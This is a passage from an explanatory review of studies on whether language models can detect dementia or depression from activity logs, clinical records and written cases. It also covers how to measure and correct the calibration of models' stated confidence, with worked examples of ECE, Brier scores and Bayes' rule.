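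The diary raised the agent's scores by 0.125 for each kind of mood but by only 0.01 for availability, probably because people write about their feelings in a diary, while their availability may depend more on their routine. The result suggests that phone data are a poor substitute for asking people how they feel.

The 4,112 surveys came from only 50 people, so the results are less precise than they look. The researchers tested the agent only on surveys that people had completed, and hid the diary entries from it. People may skip surveys or leave their phones behind when they feel worst, so the test does not show how well the agent would work at those times. Each prediction also took 30 to 90 seconds and about 90,000 tokens, which would be expensive for large numbers of people.

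PULSE and OAK-Mind both performed better than a single prompt by giving the model a more structured way to examine a person's data. Both also used the person's own past as a reference, which makes them more relevant to monitoring than to screening.

### Patients and narrower uses

People already in treatment are a more natural group for monitoring. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Digital Phenotyping* reports that, for people with major depressive episodes, language models predicted changes in severity better than conventional models when the language models were fine-tuned or given solved examples in the prompt. When Ji and colleagues adapted the zero-shot version for GPT-5.4 and the GLOBEM students, it was right only 29% of the time. The two tests used different participants and models, so the gap does not show how much solved examples help, but it is a reason not to assume that the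 zero-shot version would work as well.

A language model can also help train a smaller model. *Explainable Prediction from Mobile Sensing Data through LLM-guided Concept Integration* (Wang, Azimi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini a summary of how each person's past week differed from the previous 28 days, and had it rate how abnormal the week looked in five areas, including sleep, activity and heart-related measures. The researchers used these ratings, along with people's actual outcomes, to train a small model that makes predictions without a language model.

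The small model reached an F1 of 0.756 for negative mood and 0.765 on a depression dataset, where it tied for first place. If half the cases were positive, labelling every case as positive would score 0.67. Training uses the language model's general knowledge but corrects it using real outcomes. Once trained, the small model could run without sending each new record to an outside company.

In *LENS*, Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to turn sensor data directly into a written description of symptoms. Their data came from 258 people with diagnosed major depression, who rated their symptoms up to three times a day for 90 days. Because everyone had the diagnosis, the study could test whether the model described symptom severity correctly, but not whether it could tell depressed people from others.

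The researchers intend LENS for people already receiving care, whose clinicians would read the description before an appointment. They explicitly do not propose it for screening or diagnosis. Thirteen mental health professionals rated 117 of the descriptions and generally found them comprehensive and clinically meaningful. In other research, clinicians valued such summaries more than a model's classification of whether someone was depressed, partly because they could discuss the summaries with the patient.

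## Can general knowledge replace clinical expertise?

Using a language model's general knowledge requires no diagnosed patients and no specialist. If that knowledge were enough to interpret a record of daily life, a family could use a chatbot to screen a grandmother for illness. Experiments so far give little support for this, but many used older models, small groups or sparse data. Researchers have also tested models on medical facts, written cases, clinic records and real patients, which shows more clearly which parts of a clinician's work a model can do.

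### The case for general knowledge

Large language models are trained on more medical text than any doctor could read. *ADRD-Bench* (Zhao, Nabrzyski and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 1,352 dementia questions from existing medical benchmarks and 149 new questions about caring for someone with dementia. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model, scored highest on the medical questions (93%), and GPT-5.2 scored highest on the caregiving questions (97%). Models with extra medical training had no clear advantage on the caregiving questions. Zhao and colleagues note that some models may have seen the older questions in training, which would inflate their scores on those questions.

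Models also do well on written cases, which describe a patient's symptoms and test results and ask for the disease. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) turned 304 published cases into a harder, step-by-step exercise, in which the model or doctor received a short opening description and had to request every further finding. The best model-based system solved about 80% of the cases. Practising doctors, who could not look anything up, averaged 20%. This suggests that models can choose useful questions and tests, in addition to diagnosing from a complete description.

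In 2023, *Can LLMs like GPT-4 Outperform Traditional AI Tools in Dementia Diagnosis?* found that GPT-4 did not outperform traditional tools on two sets of clinic data. In 2024, researchers used GPT-4 to look for signs of cognitive decline in real clinical notes, and it again did no better than conventional models. However, the models made different mistakes and did better in combination.

### Questioning real patients

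*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Patients typed their answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training, but it had detailed prompts that the researchers refined with clinicians. The prompts guided it from opening questions through a medical history to a list of possible diagnoses, and it chose each new question to fill gaps in the information it had about the patient.

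Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's answers used the patient's records to settle on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of 98 patients (90%). The diagnosis was in the top three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%).

Other doctors then compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's own doctors, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the clinic doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinic doctors also had more information, because they could examine the patient, read the medical records and see AMIE's conversation.

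This is good evidence that a general model can take a useful medical history, but the 90% may be somewhat too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement, without a diagnostic test to confirm it. The clinic had sent AMIE's list to the doctors before the appointment, and they reported reading the material in 44 of the 60 surveys they returned. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses used to score it.

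The study also provides little evidence about dementia or depression. It excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them, and only 39% of the patients were known to be 50 or older. Each patient came with one main complaint and could describe it, but someone unaware of their own cognitive decline could not report it.

### What a written case already contains

Suppose a doctor writes this about the 78-year-old woman (the note is invented):

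> Daughter reports that her mother has gradually stopped phoning friends over the past year and twice left the hob on. Hearing normal. Denies low mood.

The note is short because the doctor has already gathered and sorted through much of the evidence. She interviewed the daughter, established that the change was gradual, looked for a safety problem and checked two other explanations for the missing calls. A model that reads the note and suggests dementia benefits from all of this work. The sensor log for the same month contains thousands of events, only a few of which are phone calls, and has no record of the woman's hearing or what her daughter has noticed.

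A patient's own complaint, which a sensor log lacks, also narrows the problem. In the AMIE conversations that ended with a correct list of possible diagnoses, the list was already much more accurate after the first exchange than in the other conversations. Further questions improved these lists but did not correct the others. The opening complaint therefore seems to have mattered a great deal.

Clinic records can contain even more of the answer. *AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general models could use case files from ADNI, a large research collection, to classify each person as cognitively normal or as having MCI or Alzheimer's disease. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-5-mini 77%, while answering "MCI" every time would score 45%. Both models did much better than any zero-shot model has with a record of daily activities.

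The files included cognitive test scores, brain scans and assessments of how well people managed in daily life. One common assessment is the Clinical Dementia Rating, which a clinician assigns after interviewing the patient and an informant. In ADNI, it averaged 0.02 for people with normal cognition, 0.45 for those with MCI and 0.94 for those with Alzheimer's disease. If a file contains this rating, it already includes a clinician's judgement that largely separates the three groups.

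### Knowing the facts and judging a patient

Some models need more than good clinical data. *Dementia-Agents* (Shen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 1,066 people from two cognitive neurology services, covering risk factors, a detailed cognitive test and questionnaires completed by carers. It compared how four fairly small models and the researchers' own system classified people as healthy, having MCI or having dementia. In the researchers' system, five trained models each assess one kind of evidence and a coordinator combines their estimates.

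The test group had 103 people, 41 of them with dementia, so answering "dementia" every time would score 40%.

| Model | No examples | One example per group | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| InternVL3.5 | 46% | 41% | 64% |
| Hulu-Med, a medical model | 42% | 40% | 65% |
| LLaVA-Med, a medical model | 35% | 40% | 69% |
| Dementia-Agents | 48% | not tested | 76% |

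When given one example per group, both medical models classified all 103 people as having dementia. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the records, which are full of statements about memory and behaviour and so resemble text about dementia even when the person described does not have it.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Hulu-Med answered 88% of the medical questions in *ADRD-Bench* correctly, but it could not tell a healthy person from one with dementia when given their test results. Larger models would probably do better, as the ADNI results suggest, but a high score on dementia questions is poor evidence that a model can classify patients.

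One reason may be that models treat common associations as universal truths, as Zhao and colleagues describe in *ADRD-Bench*. One question that most models got wrong asked whether this statement was true or false: "The Alzheimer's patient is unable to perform basic activities of daily living." The expected answer was "false", because people in the early stages can usually still wash, dress and eat by themselves. The question is loosely worded, but 85% of the models answered "true". Claude Opus 4.5 described the stages correctly and still chose "true", because this loss of ability is typical of advanced disease.

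The same mistake would matter a great deal in reading an activity log. If a model associates Alzheimer's disease with people no longer dressing and eating, it will classify a woman who still does both as healthy, even if she has begun to struggle with harder tasks.

Some models are also less reliable at finding mistakes in medical text than at answering questions. *ADRD-Bench* includes 29 items that ask a model to find an error in a clinical note. GPT-5.2 got 27 right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 18 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 14, although all three scored about 90% on the medical questions as a whole.

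### How common is the sign in healthy people?

Medical texts often list the signs of a disease. To use a sign, a reader also needs to know how often it occurs in people without the disease, and texts rarely give that figure for everyday behaviour.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 100 women like the one in the example are impaired, and that six of those 20 (30%) have a sharp fall in phone calls during the month. Whether and how strongly such a fall suggests impairment depends on how many of the 80 unimpaired women also have one.

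| Unimpaired women with the same fall | Everyone with the fall | Chance that a woman with the fall is impaired |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 80 (5%) | 10 | 60% |
| 12 of 80 (15%) | 18 | 33% |
| 24 of 80 (30%) | 30 | 20% |

In the last row, the fall provides no information, because 20% of the women were impaired to begin with. The statement "people with dementia often withdraw from social life" is equally true in all three rows, so a model that has learned only this cannot identify which row applies.

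A supervised model estimates both frequencies from its training data. General knowledge could in principle include them, since some research papers report them. But the figures depend on each study's sensors and participants. Even the link between education and impairment ran in opposite directions in the *ADMarker* and smartphone studies.

Clinicians would also have trouble with this. Few of them have seen a month of motion-sensor data from a healthy 78-year-old, so they can't know from experience how much such records normally vary. This part of the task requires data from many ill and healthy people, which bedside experience doesn't supply. But clinicians can ask about the phone calls and don't have to rely on the log.

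*From Classification to Clinical Insights* (Englhardt, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows what can happen when a model receives a description of a disease, in this case depression, without these frequencies. The models received 28 days of phone and Fitbit data from students in the GLOBEM study. Half of the 90 records came from students who had just reported no symptoms on the PHQ-4, and half from students who scored 6 or more out of 12. Leaving out everyone in between made the task easier than real screening.

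The best result was 61%, from Google's PaLM 2 with step-by-step reasoning and an explanation of each measurement. The 95% interval is about 51% to 71%, so the model probably did better than guessing, but perhaps not by much. GPT-3.5 answered "no" for every student.

The researchers then added the criteria for depression from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*. Accuracy fell to 49% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4. GPT-4 now classified all 45 students with symptoms as depressed, but also 44 of the 45 without them.

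The criteria were accurate, but they are meant for clinicians, who can ask about mood, loss of interest and thoughts of death. Sensors measure little of this. Poor sleep and low activity appear in the data, but many students without depression have both. Adding the criteria seems to have made these common patterns look more like symptoms. GPT-3.5 always answered "no" and GPT-4 almost always answered "yes", which also suggests that the wording of a prompt can affect the answer more than the person's data do.

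### Which cues do the models use?

A model might identify the right signs of dementia and still give them the wrong weight. Peled-Cohen and colleagues examined this with 514 transcripts of people describing the Cookie Theft picture. Ten lay people, from a group of 27 with no experience of caring for someone with dementia, judged each transcript as healthy or impaired. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the same transcripts. The researchers compared each group's majority vote with the clinical diagnosis.

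| | Lay people | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed speakers recognised | 57% | 60% |
| Healthy speakers recognised (calculated from the reported errors) | about 72% | about 79% |

The models did slightly better than the lay people, but they still missed four in ten of the people with a diagnosis.

To find out which cues mattered, the researchers worked with a neurologist and a neuropsychologist to define 38 features of a description, such as whether the speaker mentions the mother or uses a rich vocabulary. GPT-4o marked each feature as present or absent in every transcript. A statistical model estimated how strongly each feature predicted the lay people's judgements, the language models' judgements and the diagnosis.

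Only four features clearly predicted the lay people's judgements: vague language, short sentences, mentioning the girl, and mentioning the mother. All four also predicted the diagnosis, but the lay people took short sentences as a sign of health, when they were more common in people with dementia.

The language models used many more cues. Interrupted or halting speech multiplied the odds of a "dementia" judgement by almost nine, while a rich vocabulary cut the odds by about three-quarters. The models also responded to cues that did not clearly predict the diagnosis, including whether a speaker sounded lighthearted or sad.

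The 38 features explained the models' judgements much better than they explained the diagnosis. This could mean the models apply textbook associations more rigidly than is warranted for real patients. But part of the difference may arise simply because GPT-4o both marked the features and supplied one of the three votes.

The 88 transcripts that only the models got wrong are more worrying. In these, the models judged the speaker healthy whenever features such as hesitation, repetition and grammatical mistakes were absent. They could easily miss someone in the early stages who still speaks fluently.

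No clinician judged the transcripts, so the study does not show how well an expert would do with the same text. The clinicians who made the diagnoses had much more information, and a specialist with only a transcript might also miss many cases. The lay people were mostly young and were not native English speakers, so relatives who know the speaker well might do better.

### What guidelines and tools add

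If a language model's general knowledge is not enough, developers can supply some of the missing clinical expertise. AD-CARE gives a language model diagnostic guidelines, solved example cases and tools. One tool measures the hippocampus, a part of the brain that shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, and another calculates genetic risk. The model selects the tools that suit the available data, runs them and writes a report.

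Hou and colleagues compared eight language models with and without this help on the ADNI files. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose from 69% to 79%, GPT-4o from 70% to 80%, and GPT-5-mini from 77% to just under 80%. With the help, all eight scored within two percentage points of one another, so the choice of model made little difference.

The guidelines may not explain most of AD-CARE's improvement, because the comparison added guidelines, examples and tools together. In OAK-Mind, removing the supplied literature reduced the number of correct predictions by only one to four per task, and adding the diagnostic criteria for depression made GPT-4 perform worse. AD-CARE probably did better because its guidelines refer to things that the files contain, such as memory scores and brain scans. Guidance on dementia would be less useful with an activity log, which contains few of the findings that the guidance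 relies on.

AD-CARE also helped doctors. Two neurologists and three radiologists diagnosed 100 ADNI cases from the files alone, and then again with AD-CARE's report.

| Reader | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AD-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Junior neurologist | 69% | 79% |
| Senior neurologist | 77% | 83% |
| Junior radiologist | 69% | 80% |
| Intermediate radiologist | 71% | 81% |
| Senior radiologist | 76% | 85% |

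The median time per case fell from 59 seconds to 23 with AD-CARE. But every doctor read the cases without AD-CARE first, then reread them with it later the same day. Familiarity alone would make them faster and might make them more accurate. A fairer test would have half the doctors start with AD-CARE and leave several weeks between the two readings.

AD-CARE scores about 80% on ADNI, while specialists working without it scored 69% to 77%. This does not show that AD-CARE has overtaken specialists, because the study tested only how well doctors classify a file in about a minute. They could not question the patient, call a relative or order another test. The correct answers also came from clinicians who had assessed the patients, so the score measures how well AD-CARE reproduces expert judgement from data that experts had collected.

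*Dementia-Agents* gives some idea of which data matter. Leaving out the cognitive test reduced performance most when the system classified people as healthy, MCI or dementia. Accuracy fell from 76% to 71%, or five fewer people classified correctly. Leaving out the carers' questionnaires reduced performance most when the system identified the type of dementia. Passive sensors collect neither kind of evidence, because someone has to test the patient or ask the family.

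### What clinicians wanted from the model

Englhardt and colleagues also showed sensor data to eight mental health professionals, six of them with doctorates in clinical psychology. Each imagined receiving a month of data before a first meeting with a patient. They looked at graphs of one student's sleep, movement and phone use, then read GPT-4's comments on the same data and asked it further questions.

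The clinicians were interested in using such a tool, but not for diagnosis. They liked it when GPT-4 pointed to specific dates, such as a night with very little sleep, because they could ask the patient what had happened. One said the tool might do less harm if it offered "questions for a therapist to ask instead of conclusions". Others imagined going through the data with a patient, for example to look for triggers of panic attacks or early signs that a treatment was working.

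They also worried that a quick summary would tempt them to stop thinking. One said a therapist short of time might accept GPT-4's comments as the answer without looking at the data. Another pointed out that a model focused on symptoms could overlook family conflict or other circumstances that explain the symptoms.

Eight volunteers who saw a demonstration can't show whether the tool improves care, but their preference makes sense given the results above. Unlike a wrong diagnosis, a question such as "What happened on the 14th?" is useful even if the unusual night had nothing to do with depression.

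### Which parts of expertise can a model replace?

Clinical expertise combines several skills, and the evidence is different for each.

| Part of the work | Evidence | Can general knowledge replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about the disease | The best models in Zhao and colleagues scored above 90% | Largely, though models can overgeneralise |
| Asking about a complaint | AMIE listed the final diagnosis for 90% of patients in Brodeur and colleagues | Largely, for one physical complaint and with a doctor supervising; a model with only a log can't ask |
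| Examining and testing | Tools and examples raised accuracy by up to 11 points in Hou and colleagues | No; tools can analyse a scan or test, but someone has to carry it out |
| Knowing how much a sign means | Diagnostic criteria led GPT-4 to call 89 of 90 students depressed in Englhardt and colleagues; training raised accuracy from 48% to 76% in Shen and colleagues | Not reliably; data from diagnosed and healthy people can supply it |
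| Choosing a sensible next step | Doctors' plans were more practical than AMIE's in Brodeur and colleagues | Partly |
| Learning from how cases turn out | None of these studies tested it | Unknown |

The model in LLMSense had general knowledge and a log, but no complaint, examination or informant, and no data on how healthy people of the same age spend their days. With so little information, it unsurprisingly did barely better than a rule of always answering "impaired".

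A newer model would have better factual knowledge and probably better reasoning, but it would still lack information about the person and about what is normal in such records. A clinic could collect both by fully assessing everyone the model flags and a random sample of those it clears, then recording the results alongside the logs. After enough cases, the clinic would know how often a fall in phone calls goes with impairment among its own patients. It could then include that figure in the prompt or use the records to train a supervised model.

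## How far to trust the model's stated confidence

A model's 90% confidence that someone is impaired can be trusted only if about nine in ten of the people given that figure turn out to be impaired. This matters because if the model's output for the 78-year-old woman's log were "impaired, 90% sure", her family would probably take it more seriously than "impaired, 55% sure", and her doctor might act sooner.

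### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it for a number along with its answer. This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text like the rest of the reply. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that six chat models gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers to one set of questions, much as people do.

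The second method uses token probabilities. Before a model writes its next word, it gives every candidate a score. If the permitted answers are A for "impaired" and B for "not impaired", software can convert the two scores into a probability:

P(A) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

For example, if a model gives answer A a score of 2 and the only other answer a score of 1, A has a probability of 73%. Some companies don't release these scores. The scores also mean little if the model reasons in writing first, because once it has written "so the answer is A", A is almost certain to follow, however weak the evidence was. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on human preferences.

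The third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Eight "impaired" answers out of ten would give a confidence of 80%. This takes ten runs instead of one, and consistent answers can still be wrong. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, point out that every run can share the same bias from the prompt or lack the same piece of evidence. On published case reports, agreement between runs separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.58, compared with 0.76 for token probabilities.

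Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. In one test with medical questions, described below, a small LLaMA model stated an average confidence of 97%, while its token probabilities averaged 28%. Each question had four options, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

Readers also need to check what the number refers to. "Not impaired, 80% sure" means a 20% probability of impairment.

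### Checking the number on ten people

Suppose the model gives ten invented people a probability of impairment, and full assessments then establish who is impaired.

| Stated probability | People | Impaired | Share impaired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots each row as a point. The horizontal position is the average stated probability, and the vertical position is the fraction of people in the group who are impaired. The three points are (0.9, 0.75), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.2, 0). If the model were perfectly calibrated, they would all lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. All three fall below it, so the model overestimates the risk in every group.

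Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (people in the group / all people) × gap

In the example, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. It is also unreliable in small samples. In a group of two people, the share impaired can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a perfectly calibrated prediction of 20% would produce a gap.

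The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for an impaired person and 0 for anyone else:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − y)²

A person given a 90% probability of impairment adds 0.01 to the sum if they are impaired and 0.81 if they are not. The sum for all ten people is 1.96, so the score, which is the average, is about 0.20. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect.

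Most of the studies below apply these formulas to the model's confidence that its answer is right, instead of to the probability of illness.

### Perfect calibration without any ability to tell people apart

Five of the ten people are impaired. A program that ignored the logs and gave everyone a 50% probability would therefore be perfectly calibrated.

| | The model | 50% for everyone |
|---|---|---|
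| ECE | 0.14 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The program has a lower ECE than the model, although its predictions don't distinguish ill people from well ones. Calibration only requires the predicted probabilities to match the rate of illness on average within each group, which can hold even when everyone is in a single group. The model has the better Brier score because that measure also rewards giving higher probabilities to people who are ill.

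In *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026), a language model received tables of real patients' clinical data and stated 93.7% confidence for every patient, although it was right for only 68.3%. The researchers then trained other models to estimate the chance that each answer was right. A simple one cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.254 to 0.043, but its AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.55, little better than guessing. A more complex one had a worse ECE (0.080) but a much better AUC (0.71), so it would be more useful for deciding which answers to check.

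### Confidence on general questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including science trivia, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles and somewhat underconfident on the easier science and reading questions.

One set, *LifeEval*, varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model received a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, guessed the age at death, and gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US life tables. The models' stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but much less than the real probability did. It averaged 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the real figure was 9.6%, and 80.5%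 for 20 years, when the real figure was 92.0%.

Inferring illness from an activity log is more like *LifeEval* than trivia, because the available facts can't settle the answer and a good reply has to reflect that uncertainty. If the same pattern holds for logs, models should be most overconfident where the evidence is weakest. But the models may have seen the life tables in training, and no comparable table gives the probability of dementia for a particular month of activities.

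Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than chat models, with an average ECE on *LifeEval* of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their stated confidence also followed the real probability more closely, with a correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.48. Poor calibration is therefore not inherent to language models, and current models may do better still.

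### When clinical information is missing or conflicting

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. It then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and tested the models again. The last two columns of the table show the results after this change. A confident error is a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 80%.

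| Model | Right, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 37% | 42% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | 24% | 76% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions. When the correct option was removed, its average confidence fell to 69%, but it still chose a wrong answer four times out of five. The other models remained far more confident.

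The test is somewhat unfair because the description of the patient was still complete. A model that had worked out the right answer would find it missing from the list. "Insufficient information" would not describe that problem accurately, and "none of the above" would have been clearer. The low rates in the fourth column therefore show that models strongly tend to pick a listed answer, but they are weaker evidence of how models respond to a gap in a patient's history.

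Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The warnings lowered average confidence by four points for GPT-4o mini and by less than two for the other models. Because no details had been removed, such small drops were partly justified.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, on 45 artificial cases. The model had to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and cognitive problems caused by depression. Nazzal removed an informant's account, cognitive test results or a mood assessment from some cases, and included evidence for both conditions in others. The model received each case with three versions of the prompt.

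The model was right in 93.5% of the trials that had a correct answer, but its average confidence was 78.4%, so overall it was underconfident. It also became less confident when details were missing. In moderately clear Alzheimer-type cases, missing details reduced its confidence from 85% to 69% and its accuracy from 100% to 78%.

The model did worse when the evidence conflicted. In moderate Alzheimer-type cases with some signs of depression, it was right in four of nine trials (44%) but stated 73% confidence. These trials produced five of the seven errors in the whole test, but the five came from only three different cases, so the exact figures mean little. Mistaking dementia for depression is still a concern, because many people with early dementia also have low mood, and a confident diagnosis of depression could delay further tests.

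Nazzal also included 27 trials in which the evidence was meant to be evenly balanced. In all 27, the model correctly indicated that more information was needed. Yet its average confidence was 64% to 71%, when about 50% would be appropriate for a choice between two equally likely conditions.

### Training a model to be less sure of its mistakes

Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Arguments*, trained small models to build a diagnosis in stages. The models first learned to extract the facts of a case and list possible diagnoses. They then learned to justify the leading diagnosis and argue against the rest. Finally, they learned to give a conclusion with low, medium or high confidence and to name any missing information. A larger model wrote the examples they imitated, and other language models selected the best ones.

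The researchers checked confidence on 50 written cases, running each five times. They compared the staged training with a single round on the same complete arguments.

| | Trained in one stage | Trained in three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 32.3% | 37.3% |
| Answers given with high confidence | 67 of 250 | 43 of 250 |
| Accuracy of those answers | 35.2% | 82.2% |
| Confident errors, as a share of all answers | 17.4% | 3.1% |

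Part of the improvement came from the second model using "high" less often. If it had given 43 high-confidence answers with the first model's accuracy, confident errors would still have fallen to about 11%. The rest came from the label distinguishing right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

The result is promising but limited. The model was still wrong most of the time. The 43 confident answers came from repeated runs, so they may cover far fewer than 43 cases. Language models graded the diagnoses and gave partial credit. The method trained the model to reason about written cases from medical journals, which describe symptoms and test results that an activity log would not contain.

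Other researchers train the model's stated confidence directly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models rarely stated a confidence below 50%, even for wrong answers. They had Qwen3-8B answer each training question 50 times, then trained it to state a confidence based partly on how often it had been right. ECE fell from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics, the subject of the training, and from 0.47 to 0.25 on general questions. But on the general questions, the model also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. Further training that rewarded both accuracy and calibration largely solved this problem.

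A model's internal calculations may predict its accuracy better than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used the internal calculations of small open models to predict how often each model would answer a question correctly. In one model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The pattern that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the pattern that predicted stated confidence. When a model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the two patterns pointed in opposite directions. This is a reason to try asking for confidence in a separate query, although Miao and Ungar tested only general questions.

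### Few results from sensor data

Almost all of this evidence comes from exam questions, general knowledge and written cases. According to *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), earlier medical studies of confidence used questions, multiple-choice tests and health records, always with complete information. A month of sensor data is unlike any of these because it has gaps and gives indirect evidence.

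Published calibration results for sensor data seem rare. *HealthSLM-Bench* (2025), for example, scores small language models on wearable data by accuracy and average error, neither of which measures calibration.

*Project Hermes* (2026), which describes a system for checking health predictions from wearables, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 on 47 cases. ECE is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of predictions. If the 47 cases were spread evenly over five groups, a perfectly calibrated system would score about 0.1 by chance alone. *Project Hermes* also gives the largest gap in any group as 0.06. An average gap can't exceed the largest one, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong.

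*MC-TRCM* (2026) compared several conventional models that predict mental health from phone and wearable data. No model was the best calibrated on every outcome, so a model that is well calibrated for depression scores may not be for anxiety scores. Much of the predictive information came from people's symptoms and clinical background rather than from the sensors.

*HiPAD* (2026), which estimated depression from people's walking, speech and video recordings, compared a fine-tuned language model with an older text model. The language model was better at deciding whether someone was depressed, but its severity scores were too extreme. They ranged from 0.7 to 9.8 on the validation data, while the older model's ranged from 2 to 5. As a result, fixed cutoffs for mild and severe depression put people in the wrong groups. The problem is with scores rather than probabilities, but it resembles overconfidence,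 and the researchers conclude that such models need recalibration before use.

None of these results reveals how often a language model is right when it reads a month of home activities and states 90%.

### One test result, two meanings

Even a confidence figure that was accurate in one group can be badly wrong in another. In LLMSense, 12 of the 16 people (75%) were impaired. In a general group of older people, the share might be nearer 5%. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in both groups and flags the woman as impaired.

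Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the model is to flag an impaired person than an unimpaired one. The model flags 80% of impaired people and 20% of unimpaired people, so the ratio is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.

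| | 75% impaired | 5% impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the result | 3 to 1 | 1 to 19 |
| Odds after multiplying by 4 | 12 to 1 | 4 to 19 |
| Probability of impairment | 12/13 = 92% | 4/23 = 17% |

The log and the model's answer could be identical in both cases. The log doesn't show which group the woman comes from, so the model lacks that information unless the prompt includes the prevalence.

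Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 people, 50 of them impaired, the results would be:

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 190 false alarms | 230 |
| Cleared | 10 missed cases | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

For every impaired person it finds, the model flags almost five healthy ones. Each of the 190 healthy people flagged might face weeks of worry and an appointment at a memory clinic, while the ten impaired people it misses might feel wrongly reassured. Someone the model clears still has a 1.3% chance of impairment, down from 5%. In the group where 75% are impaired, that chance would be 43%.

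Accuracy is 80% in both groups, so it conceals the difference, although the majority-class baseline rises from 75% to 95%.

Real health records show the same effect. *A Multidisciplinary AI Board for Multimodal Dementia Characterization and Risk Assessment* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts who will receive a dementia diagnosis in the next few years. At three external sites, 2.9% to 8.5% of patients received one. For predictions one year ahead at the main hospital, the system had a respectable AUC of 0.75, but its positive predictive value, averaged over the range of possible cutoffs, was only about 9%. It did better than the language models it was compared with, including GPT-5, and it used medical records instead of an activity log.

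The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is optimistic. People found through screening usually have milder impairment than those in research studies, so a model would probably miss more of them.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Recalibration changes the stated probabilities without changing the model. Researchers collect the model's numbers for people with known diagnoses and fit a formula that brings the numbers into line with the outcomes. The usual formula works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

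corrected log-odds = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

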